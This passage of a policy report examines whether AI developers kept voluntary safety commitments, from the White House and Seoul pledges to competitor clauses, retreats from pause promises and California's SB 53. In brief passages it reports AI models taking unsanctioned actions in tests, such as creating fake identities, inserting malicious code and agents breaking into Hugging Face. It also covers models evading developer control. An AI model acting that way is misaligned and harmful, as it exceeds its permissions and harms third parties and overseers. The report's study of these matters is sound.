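The third criterion was also scored unevenly. Meta did not get the point, for lack of evidence that it had tested for self-replication or tool use. The reason recorded for giving Anthropic the point mentions weapons, national security, and trust and safety, but not self-replication or tool use. Elsewhere, however, the study credits Anthropic with reporting tests of autonomous replication. The September text also calls for attention to each risk only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case", but the rubric omits this qualification. A company with a weak model could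 fairly object that it had no reason to test whether the model could copy itself.

### Silence or inaction?

The study measured what companies disclosed, so a low score can mean that a company did nothing or that it did the work without disclosing it. Companies have a good reason not to publish details of how they secure model weights, since those details may help a thief. The 17% average is therefore weak evidence that companies neglected security.

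The excuse is less convincing for testing. In the first commitment, companies promised to disclose their "red-teaming and safety procedures" in their public reports, so a company that tested a covered model without disclosing the tests still broke that part of its promise. Companies also promised to publish results. Amazon, Google and Meta, all among the six top scorers, described their red-teaming but did not give the results. If their flagship models were covered, this is the clearest failure in the study, because anyone can confirm it from the companies' own documents.

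Later signers had less time to publish. The first seven companies had 17 months before the cut-off, the next eight had about 15, and Apple had five, which partly explains its score of 13%. But two months can't explain much of the gap between the first group's average of 69% and the second's of about 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments fitted the first group's business better. Inflection, however, was in the first group and scored only 37%.

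Members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74%, against 41% for everyone else. This isn't good evidence that membership improves conduct, because the members were the largest developers, with the most staff to write reports. They also received two of the 30 points for belonging to the Forum, or about seven percentage points.

The scores may also be too generous. A year after the first signing, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* quoted the independent researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, who judged that most companies were technically meeting most commitments, but often weakly. According to Transformer, OpenAI's program for rewarding people who report flaws excluded problems with its models, which were the point of the commitment, but Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI full marks for that commitment. The programs at Google, Microsoft and Meta excluded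 jailbreaks.

Transformer also cited a Washington Post report that OpenAI had rushed its internal tests of GPT-4o through in a week. Outsiders learned of this only because an employee talked. A yes-or-no criterion counts rushed and thorough testing the same.

It is also unclear how much the promises changed what companies did, since a company that already red-teamed its models could earn its points by continuing to do so. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report on what they did about each commitment six months after making it. They also want future commitments to be more precise and to fit the company that signs them. They single out Anthropic for a web page that matches each of its promises to its actions, but stress that such a page doesn't prove compliance. Meta, for example, claimed to have met its commitment to share information by publishing material about its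 models, but the researchers disagreed because they read the commitment as covering information that a company doesn't make public.

### What companies promised in Seoul

The Seoul commitments of May 2024 included a deadline that anyone could check. The British and South Korean governments announced them with 16 signers: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute (a state-backed laboratory in Abu Dhabi), xAI and Zhipu. Four more joined later: 01.AI, Magic, MiniMax and Nvidia. The list was more international than the White House's, with companies from China, South Korea, France, Canada and the United Arab Emirates.

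Companies had to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the next AI summit, held in Paris in February 2025. The full text, in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), adds eight numbered duties. Outsiders can check some of the main duties much more fully than others.

| Duty | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework before the Paris summit | Whether the document appeared on time |
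| Set thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable, and explain how the company chose them | Whether the framework contains thresholds and reasons, though not whether the company applies them |
| Assess risks before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training | Mostly what the company chooses to report |
| Develop or release no model at all if safeguards can't keep its risks below the thresholds | Very little, because the company judges the risks and may never announce a model that it abandons |
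| Assign people and resources to carry out these duties | Very little |
| Tell the public how the company is carrying them out | Whether it publishes anything, though it may withhold sensitive commercial details |
| Explain how outsiders take part in assessing risks, "if at all" | Whether an explanation exists |

The Seoul duty to hold back a dangerous model goes well beyond the White House text, which requires companies to test and report but does not require them to act on the results. But each company sets its own thresholds and decides whether its models cross them, so a company that sets a very high threshold can release almost any model without breaking its promise.

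The text also lets companies change their approach as the science develops, if they explain the change publicly. On a generous reading, this would let a company weaken even its promise to hold back a model. The commitments apply only to "frontier AI", meaning general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so a signer with weaker models could argue that it didn't need to write a framework.

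### Who published a framework?

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists the signers and their frameworks in *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The table below combines the March 2025 version of that list with the count in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), updated in December 2025.

| Outcome | Original signers | Later signers |
|---|---|---|
| Framework published by March 2025, within weeks of the deadline at the latest | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI | Magic, Nvidia |
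| Only a draft by March 2025, and a full version by December 2025 | xAI | |
| A related document that METR did not count | IBM, Samsung | |
| No framework by December 2025 | Inflection, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu | 01.AI, MiniMax |

Ten of the 16 original signers and two of the four later ones had published at least a draft within a few weeks of the deadline. IBM summarized how it already governed AI but didn't include a framework for severe risks. Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on devices such as phones. No company moved out of the bottom two rows between March and December 2025, so most of those that missed the deadline still hadn't published a framework by December.

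The deadline seems to have prompted companies to act. METR's first comparison, in August 2024, covered three frameworks, and seven months later its list had twelve. Some of the new ones appeared in the last days before the summit. This is better evidence that a promise changed companies' behavior than anything in the White House record, where nobody can separate the effect of the commitments from what companies were doing anyway.

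The Midas Project (2025), a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, applied a stricter test. Its Seoul Commitment Tracker graded each company on the components of the promise, based on the quality of its written policy and, where evidence existed, whether the company followed it. Most of the 16 original signers fell short on at least one component. They included Mistral, xAI and Meta, whose cases were very different. Mistral had published nothing, xAI had published a draft, and Meta had published a full framework with loopholes, such as a line limiting some security measures to what was "commercially practicable". The tracker credited OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and others with specifically addressing biological weapons, hacking and the risks of models acting on their own.

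### What is in the frameworks?

METR compared the twelve frameworks in more detail, checking each for nine elements. Several of these elements correspond to commitments the companies had made in Seoul.

| Element | Frameworks that contain it | Companies without it |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on release, accountability, plans for updates (three elements) | 12 | none |
| Security of model weights | 11 | Naver |
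| Thresholds for dangerous abilities | 9 | Cohere, Naver, Nvidia |
| Conditions for halting release | 9 | Cohere, Magic, Nvidia |
| When and how often to test | 9 | Cohere, Nvidia, xAI |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, xAI |
| Tests designed to bring out a model's full abilities | 7 | Cohere, Magic, Naver, Nvidia, xAI |

Only six companies had all nine elements: Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They were also the only ones with both thresholds and conditions for halting release and development, which the Seoul text required of every signer. So six of the 20 signers had put the central promise in writing by December 2025. A test run without much effort can make a dangerous model look safe. A provision against this was the least common element, and five of the twelve frameworks lacked one.

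METR recorded whether an element was present, but policies that include the same element can differ greatly in how strongly they bind the company. For example, METR counted both OpenAI and xAI as having thresholds. OpenAI's framework rules out releasing a model rated High until the company has sufficiently reduced the risks, while xAI's describes thresholds and procedures that the company "may utilize".

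*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the content of twelve frameworks published after the Seoul summit and found a median of about 18%. A company that matched its peers' best practice on every point would have scored 54%, about three times the median. The study also found the commitments so vague that outsiders would struggle to predict what a company would do, or to tell afterwards whether it had kept its word. The Seoul text set a deadline for publishing a framework but let companies decide how firm its commitments would be.

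### The Paris Call of 2026

On November 9, 2026, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The countries were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway (Nichols 2026, *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*). The companies included Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI (Stanciuc 2026, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

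The companies promised to have mechanisms for shutting their systems down, to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". Each company can decide when testing is appropriate, so one that never invited an outside tester could still claim to have kept its promise. This makes the newest of the three promises on outside testing weaker than the oldest, made in 2023, which was to involve independent experts in every major release within scope. The Seoul signers had already agreed only to consider external evaluations "as appropriate", though they also endorsed external red-teaming as a best practice.

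The Paris Call also sets no deadlines and no common limits on risk, so there will never be a date on which anyone can show that a company has missed its commitments. Other passages are too general to break. For example, in the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), the signers "reaffirm" a "common responsibility" for building AI that is safe and widely available. The French AI safety group CeSIA complained that the Call has no means of enforcement.

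Google and Meta had signed both earlier promises but stayed out of this one, so its looser wording did not bring the wider participation that might have justified it. Mistral did sign, even though it had missed its Seoul promise, and METR had still found no safety framework from it ten months after that deadline.

### Which promises did companies keep?

Companies most reliably kept promises that were easy to keep or helped sell the product. All 16 White House signers reported what their flagship models could do, and all except Apple listed uses they considered inappropriate. All 16 also earned the point for joining an AI safety forum, since each belonged to a consortium set up by the US government. However, Wang and colleagues found no evidence that companies shared confidential information about their models with the government through the consortium.

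Companies had the next-best record on promises that set a date and called for something the public could see. Twelve of the 20 Seoul signers published at least a draft framework close to the deadline, though many of the documents lacked detail.

Companies did worst on promises about internal work or access for outsiders. Only Anthropic described a program for detecting threats from its own staff. Only Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to let a government institute test their models, and only they were credited with testing for every listed risk. No company earned the point for helping citizens understand AI, although this would have been cheap and good for its image, so cost doesn't explain every failure. That commitment was so vague that companies may not have known what it required.

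This ranking partly reflects the method, which counts only public documents and so will always give low scores to promises about work the public can't see. But it also resembles the record of Responsible Care, whose members reduced accidents at their own plants but not pollution.

Nobody has been able to score companies on their promise to hold back a dangerous model. OpenAI's delay of GPT-6 Astra is a rare visible case of a company acting in the spirit of that promise, but other cases, and breaches, may have gone unannounced. Outsiders can check whether the promise is still in writing. In July 2026, Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported on a review by seven outside experts for the Future of Life Institute, which has long campaigned for strong action on AI risk. The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened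 or dropped earlier commitments to pause development if their models approached dangerous thresholds. Seven months earlier, these four were among the six companies whose frameworks contained all of METR's elements.

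## Which companies broke the testing norm, and did others follow?

Between February and July 2025, OpenAI, Google and xAI each launched a model without publishing a report on its tests. Most of the reports appeared within weeks, and in most cases the company or someone close to it said the tests had taken place. The largest developers have more lastingly loosened their promises to hold back a dangerous model, or to protect it strongly, regardless of what their rivals do.

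### Missing and late reports

Outsiders can date a report to the day, but they usually have only the company's word that it tested the model before release.

| Release | Tests before release | Public report |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's R1, January 20, 2025 | No dangerous-ability tests reported at launch | Some safety results in September 2025 |
| OpenAI's Deep Research, February 2, 2025 | Yes, according to OpenAI | After 23 days |
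| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 25, 2025 | Yes, according to Google | After 22 days, with fuller results after 34 |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1, April 14, 2025 | No dangerous-ability tests reported | No system card, but some safety results a month later |
| xAI's Grok 4, July 9, 2025 | Yes, according to an adviser to xAI | After 42 days |
| Meta's Muse Spark, April 8, 2026 | Yes, according to Meta | Dated 20 days after launch |

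Google told the news site TechCrunch that it had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro and was holding back the model card because the release was "experimental". By that account, only the report was late. The excuse is weak, because Google opened the model to free users within a week, and calling a model experimental does not change the risks of letting anyone use it. In August 2025, 60 British lawmakers accused Google of breaking its Seoul promise. Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google now assesses a new frontier model before its first external release, except for low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers. A release to the general public would not obviously qualify for that exception.

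OpenAI said GPT-4.1 would not get a system card because it "is not a frontier model." A month later, it added the model to a new web page of safety results on matters such as refusals and jailbreaks. The day after GPT-4.1's launch, OpenAI had adopted a new version of its *Preparedness Framework*, in which it promises to test every frontier model it plans to release, as well as smaller updates with unexpectedly large gains in ability. Its own Safety Advisory Group settles doubtful cases, so the company can exempt a model from a promise by how it classifies the model.

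xAI could not give that explanation, because it had advertised Grok 4 as the most intelligent model in the world. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticized xAI for the missing model card. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, replied that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous abilities, but xAI published no results until August 20, and the card did not explain the delay. xAI released cards with its next models, Grok 4 Fast in September and Grok 4.1 in November.

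By 2026 the main complaint about xAI was about the quality of its tests. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine developers, found "gaping holes" in them, including a lack of data on whether xAI's models could carry out AI research. It also found no procedure for how crossing a threshold would affect the decision to release a model. Both problems can exist even when a company publishes a card for every model.

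Muse Spark is harder to classify. On launch day, Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) described extensive tests before deployment and referred readers to a safety report for the results. But Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* (2026) is dated April 28, 20 days after launch. Meta may have revised an earlier version, so the date alone doesn't prove that the report was late. A 20-day delay also wouldn't clearly break Meta's own rules, because its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* promises a report only "in a timely manner".

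The same framework lets Meta try out a model on a limited percentage of its users after a preliminary assessment, and publish the findings when it releases the model more widely. Meta has billions of users, so even a small percentage is a lot of people. Meta also tested a later variant less fully. The *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* describes a "targeted subset" of the earlier tests, chosen for their relevance to the variant's stronger reasoning. Meta disclosed this, but a count of tested and untested models would not show the reduced testing.

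### Chinese developers

DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba signed neither the White House nor the Seoul commitments, so they broke no promise to those governments by releasing models without such reports. It is more accurate to say that they never adopted the norm than that they broke it.

When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, it published a technical paper but no tests of whether the model could help with weapons or hacking. It published safety results that September, in a revised, peer-reviewed version of the paper in *Nature*. These results mostly covered harmful answers and jailbreaks, and they don't show what DeepSeek had tested before release.

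In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute gave DeepSeek and Alibaba an F for risk assessment, the part of its Index that covers testing. Neither had published a safety framework, though the Institute credited Alibaba with disclosing more than its peers about its models' tendency to act against their developers' intentions. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, also received an F and had no framework, although it had promised in Seoul to publish one. The grades are based on evidence up to June 3, 2026, so they reflect the companies' general practice rather than their newest models.

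Moonshot, which the Index doesn't grade, reported testing Kimi K3.1 Pro, released on October 23, 2026, for a dangerous ability. According to a Next Web report on the launch, Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data, which cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. That was still far above the previous model's 33%. Anyone has been able to download Kimi K3.1 Pro since November 4.

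### Which models did outsiders test?

Government testers had early access to some models before the reporting lapses of 2025. American and British institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before their releases in late 2024. Google told *Time* magazine that Britain's AI Security Institute had also checked Gemini 2.5, though it is unclear from that statement whether this happened before the March launch.

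The British institute has since tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for hacking ability. It recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by the two companies' models, including attempts to create fake online identities and to insert malicious code into an open-source project, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). Two involved GPT-5.6 Sol, and most of the rest came from Mythos 5. These results show the value of outside testing, but institutes can also test models after release, when the results can no longer affect the decision to launch.

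The companies' policies let them decide when outsiders are needed. OpenAI promises to work with third parties on a model's dangerous abilities only if it decides that the model warrants deeper testing, and only "when available and feasible". Google and Meta involve outside experts where they consider it appropriate. Anthropic requires outside review of its risk reports in certain circumstances, but said in February 2026 that its current models did not yet require such review. In 2023, all four had promised the White House that independent experts would take part in testing every major release covered by the promise.

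### What the competitor clauses allow

A competitor clause in a safety framework lets a company relax safeguards, such as filters on dangerous requests and security around model weights, if a rival releases a comparable model without those safeguards. The clause doesn't excuse the company from testing, and it would be hard to use without testing, since the company has to know how dangerous its own model is to compare it with the rival's.

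OpenAI's clause, dated April 15, 2025, has the most conditions. It applies if another developer builds or releases a system with High or Critical abilities and without comparable safeguards. Once OpenAI has rigorously confirmed this, it may lower its own requirements in that area of risk, provided that:

- it judges that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- it publicly acknowledges the change;
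- it remains more protective than the other developer and shares information to support that claim.

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when it appeared. The last condition prevents OpenAI from lowering its standards all the way to those of a careless rival, but OpenAI would still be setting its standards relative to that rival's.

Another part of the same framework has none of these conditions. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient for release, it considers "the baseline risk from other deployments", including what other developers have done to protect similar models. A rival's weak safeguards could therefore influence an ordinary release decision at OpenAI without any public announcement.

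Google uses this looser method openly. Version 3.1 of its framework, published on April 17, 2026, lists other companies' safeguards as one of several factors in deciding whether the remaining risk of misuse is acceptable. Google reasons that if similarly capable public models have few protections, releasing its own probably adds little risk. Google can also accept a level of security because that level matches what others apply to comparable models. The passage doesn't require Google to announce that a rival affected the decision, or to stay ahead of that rival. For models able to speed up AI research, Google lists rivals' practice as a factor for security but not for safeguards on release.

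Meta's rules on risk thresholds and release decisions contain no explicit clause of this kind. When Meta decides which catastrophes its framework covers, it asks what would be possible without general-purpose AI, so a rival's dangerous model doesn't make Meta's look harmless. But one criterion for the highest risk level is whether a model could "uniquely enable" an attack. Meta could argue that its model doesn't meet that criterion if a rival's equally capable model is already available.

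| Company and date | Effect of a careless rival | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 15, 2025 | May lower the safeguards OpenAI requires | Confirmation, no meaningful rise in overall risk, public notice, more protection than the rival |
| Anthropic, February 24, 2026 | Removes the duty to delay in a close race | Protections for existing models stay in place |
| Meta, April 8, 2026 | No explicit effect | Not applicable |
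| Google, April 17, 2026 | Counts as a reason to accept the remaining risk | Google must still judge that risk acceptable |

In a footnote to its October 2024 policy, Anthropic had already reserved the right to lower its safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards. It promised that if it did so, it would acknowledge the risk and press the American government to regulate. In February 2025, Google wrote that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether other organizations adopted similar ones. All three companies had such language before xAI released Grok 4.

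### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic's first safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, dates from September 2023. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that it committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of ability. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on February 24, 2026, separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic writes of the recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

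A duty to delay remains in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines roughly as those able to compress two years of AI progress into one.

- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

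Neither duty applies when a company is in a close race with even one careless rival, which is when it has the most reason to cut corners. Anthropic also promises to make a significant effort to match a competitor's better safeguard if it could do so at similar cost, but this doesn't necessarily include delaying a model in the meantime.

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. First, its tests no longer showed clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could not make a strong argument that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. Longer laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they finished. Second, governments had acted slowly, in a political climate that favored competitiveness over safety. Third, a single company might be unable to build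 the protections that later models would need. Anthropic cited a report by the research organization RAND that described the highest level of security for model weights as "currently not possible". Anthropic also said that it could have kept the old structure by defining the future safeguards loosely enough to make compliance easy, but that this would have defeated the policy's purpose.

Unclear tests are a reason to improve the tests, or to be careful until they improve, but they don't explain why a promise should depend on rivals. Anthropic defends that condition in its policy by arguing that if one developer pauses while others continue, those with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful developer loses its ability to do safety research. An executive told *Time*, in remarks quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that unilateral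 commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

But Anthropic also wrote that this situation "has not yet arisen". It was preparing for another company to break the norm, and did not claim that one had. The same reasoning can end the norm in the five-lab example, where a company may stop testing because it expects others to stop.

Anthropic still commits unconditionally to keeping its protections against chemical and biological weapons at least as strong as they are now, publishing a risk report every three to six months, and commissioning an outside check of its procedures about once a year. In its log of later amendments, Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it may still pause whenever it considers that appropriate, though this does not require it to do so. The same month, it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of its directors, the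 power to request outside review of its risk reports.

Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its commitments. One objection he relayed was that if Anthropic couldn't make such a commitment, nobody else had a reason to. Anthropic had hoped since 2023 that its policy would start a "race to the top", and it credits the policy with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar ones within months. If making the commitment influenced other companies that much, withdrawing it could influence them too.

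Anthropic faced the criticism again in November 2026, when it was about to sell shares to the public. A statement organized by the Center for AI Safety called it "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The Center is a nonprofit directed by Hendrycks, who had defended xAI's testing of Grok 4. The organizers also cited the February decision. They counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week, including those of the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. The signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI development to speed up, so they probably disagreed about what Anthropic should have done instead.

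### How the AI Safety Index graded developers

The Future of Life Institute published the fourth edition of its Index in July 2026. Its staff gathered evidence on 37 indicators in six domains, mostly from public documents, and sent each company 35 questions. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai replied. For the first time since the Index began, xAI did not. Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A to F, each in the domains that matched their expertise. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator, and the Index averaged their grades.

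Risk assessment is the domain closest to the testing norm. It covers tests for dangerous abilities, efforts to bring out a model's full abilities, trials with human participants, independent review of the results, outside testing before release, and rewards for reporting flaws.

| Company | Overall, winter 2025 | Overall, July 2026 | Risk assessment | Safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | C+ | B- |
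| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C+ | C |
| Meta | D | D+ | D+ | C- |
| Z.ai | D | D- | F | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | F | D- |
| xAI | D | F | D- | D |
| DeepSeek | D | F | F | F |
| Mistral | not graded | F | F | F |

The Index found that the four top-ranked companies had weakened or dropped their pledges to pause. This finding is firmer than the grades because anyone can compare the old and new documents. The Index notes that some of the four made their pledges depend on competitors. Reviewers called the retreat a "moving goalpost" and wrote that it had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". For example, at the highest risk level, Meta's 2025 framework required the company to stop development if a model would uniquely enable a catastrophe and Meta could not reduce the risk, according to a summary in *Meta Frontier AI Framework*. In the 2026 version,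 the heading for that level is "Develop with Mitigations", and work may continue if Meta finds the catastrophic risks "within acceptable levels".

The grades are a poor guide to whether companies have started testing less. Like the study of the White House promises, the Index can't always distinguish companies that didn't act from those that didn't disclose what they did, and it assumes official reports are truthful. This edition also added one reviewer and new indicators on safety incidents and military work. OpenAI's overall grade fell from C+ to C, but the Index ranks it first in risk assessment, so the lower grade is probably weak evidence that it tests less.

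Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, signed the November statement against Anthropic, which the Index had ranked first. The two positions are compatible, since Anthropic's overall grade in the Index was a C+.

The Index also records improvement. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published fuller frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached, and Meta rose from sixth place to fourth. The leading companies' policies were covering risks and tests in more detail, but their commitments to stop were becoming less firm.

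### OpenAI and Anthropic pause some training

When the Index came out, Anthropic and OpenAI had both endorsed having the option to slow or pause frontier development, but only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including China, stopped together on terms that outsiders could verify. Neither offered to go first, though OpenAI did so on a small scale a few weeks later.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on August 18, 2026, described a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and error to earn rewards) on the company's latest models intended for release. OpenAI used the time to strengthen its research systems, test them with its own attacks, and extend its monitoring. Its largest planned training run remained on hold while the company studied smaller runs, and many tasks involving GPT-6 Astra stayed paused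 until they met stricter security rules. OpenAI wrote that the security work had brought "great cost and delays" to its research, and estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models.

OpenAI said it paused because its agents had broken into Hugging Face and early evidence suggested that Astra might have reached the Critical level for hacking. Its framework requires adequate safeguards during the development of a Critical model, so the company was partly following its own rule. But OpenAI had written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. It was still working on the update when it announced the pause, even though Astra might already have been Critical.

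OpenAI's pause is good evidence that competition does not always prevent a company from slowing down alone. Days earlier, Anthropic had said that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). In *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, Nolan (2026) reported that Anthropic disclosed, about two weeks after OpenAI's announcement, that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. Anthropic may not have been following OpenAI's example, because its pause followed two incidents reported in late July, one of them involving Mythos 5 in a British government test, and may have begun before OpenAI's announcement. Similar accidents may have led both companies to pause independently.

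OpenAI also faced other pressures to pause. More than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had signed a letter asking the American government to help create a way to slow frontier development if necessary. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that without a pause OpenAI would have lost more of its researchers. A Business Insider reporter, cited in The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, suggested less generously that OpenAI could advertise how good its models were at hacking and then take credit for slowing them down.

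The pauses were also narrow. OpenAI said its pause did not cover research or products for customers. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit on AI standards, told Nolan that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing", not just ad hoc decisions. A Google DeepMind employee who had signed the letter doubted that other companies would follow, because only the leaders were in a position to slow down. According to The Next Web, the employee asked whether xAI would ever do so voluntarily.

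### Imitation or shared pressure?

If companies had been copying a company that broke the norm, missing reports should have become more common after each lapse. The three lapses by OpenAI and Google between February and April 2025 fit that pattern, since they came within about ten weeks of each other, but later events do not. OpenAI published a system card for GPT-5 on launch day in August 2025, four weeks after xAI's Grok 4 appeared without one. Google released test results under its safety framework with Gemini 3 Pro that November, and by then xAI was also publishing cards at launch. The companies' excuses concerned their own products and did not mention rivals, although a company copying a rival would have little reason to admit it.

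The retreat from pausing looks much more like a common response to competition. Anthropic and Google wrote that some precautions lose much of their value if other developers don't adopt them, and OpenAI built a similar concern into its framework, so each could have retreated without another company defecting first. Some copying is still likely, since these companies read each other's policies. Google cites Anthropic's and OpenAI's among those that informed its own. Meta's timing fits imitation best, because it softened its language on stopping development six weeks after Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. But Meta rewrote its whole framework at that time, and probably began such a large rewrite earlier.

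Neither explanation fits DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, which had no established practice of this kind to abandon. They matter because their conduct might give competitors a reason to relax their own practices.

Data on how many days each company spent testing each model could separate the two explanations. If companies imitate defectors, testing times should shrink after a rival skips its tests, even if the rival's model is weak. If they respond to competition, testing times should shrink when a rival releases a strong model, even if that rival tested it thoroughly. Companies rarely publish these figures, though they could do so without revealing anything useful to an attacker. Internal messages about why a company shortened a test or delayed a report would be more direct evidence, but would probably emerge only through a lawsuit, an investigation or a whistleblower.

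Since January 2026, California has required developers to publish a report when they release a new frontier model, so a system card that appears on launch day may no longer be a sign by itself that the voluntary norm is holding.

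## What does SB 53 require before a model is released?

SB 53 requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report on each new frontier model by the day they release it. It doesn't prescribe any test or set a level of danger at which a company must withhold a model.

The law's formal name is the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, and its text appears in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025). Most of its duties concern "catastrophic risk". This means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things:

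- giving expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

This definition excludes a model that discriminates against job applicants, however many people it harms. It also excludes the risk from information that anyone could already find in much the same form without an AI model.

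### One developer from training to release

SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. A company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts training a model that it intends to train with more than that many operations. Suppose an imaginary company, Alder, starts training a general-purpose model in January 2027 and plans to use 1.2 × 10^26 operations. The law covers Alder from the first day of training. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so the law would still cover Alder if it planned 8 × 10^25 operations for the original run and 4 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning.

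The second threshold is revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year, including the revenue of affiliates (companies that control the developer, that it controls, or that have the same controlling owner). Alder and its affiliates took in $700 million in 2026, so Alder is a large frontier developer throughout 2027. If they had taken in $400 million, Alder would only have to publish a basic report on each model, report serious incidents, be honest about catastrophic risk, and protect whistleblowers. The Act's civil penalties apply only to large developers, so a smaller one would face no fine under the Act for breaking these rules, although an employee could sue it over retaliation.

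As a large developer, Alder must publish a framework on its website. The law gives no grace period to a company that has just crossed the thresholds. The framework must describe how Alder approaches ten subjects:

1. building national, international and industry standards into the framework;
2. setting thresholds for dangerous abilities and assessing whether a model has reached them;
3. applying safeguards based on those assessments;
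4. reviewing the assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company;
5. using third parties to assess risks and safeguards;
6. updating the framework, and deciding when a modified model needs a new public report;
7. protecting the weights of unreleased models from theft or tampering;
8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents;
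9. making sure that staff carry out all these processes;
10. managing the risks of using its own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

By June, Alder's engineers are using the unfinished model to write code. No customer has access to it, but Alder must now send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it makes of catastrophic risk from this internal use. These summaries are due every three months, unless Alder notifies the office of another reasonable schedule. They are confidential and exempt from the state's public records law, so the state may learn about dangers in a model that the public doesn't know exists. The law doesn't set a minimum number of assessments.

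In August, Alder gives the model to a biosecurity nonprofit to test. This does not count as deploying it, because the legal definition excludes access given mainly for development or evaluation. In September, Alder deploys the model by offering a "preview" to paying customers, so its transparency report is due by then. The law has no exception for experimental releases. In 2025, Google explained a missing report for Gemini 2.5 Pro by saying the release was experimental. Today, that explanation would excuse a missing report on a covered model only if Google could show that the release was mainly for evaluation.

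The report's basic part is undemanding. It must give Alder's website, a way to contact the company, the model's release date, the languages it supports, the types of output it produces, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. A large developer must also summarize:

- the assessments of catastrophic risk that it carried out under its framework;
- the results;
- the extent to which third-party evaluators took part;
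- anything else it did to meet the framework's requirements for that model.

A system card that contains all this information meets the requirement. Alder may redact details to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

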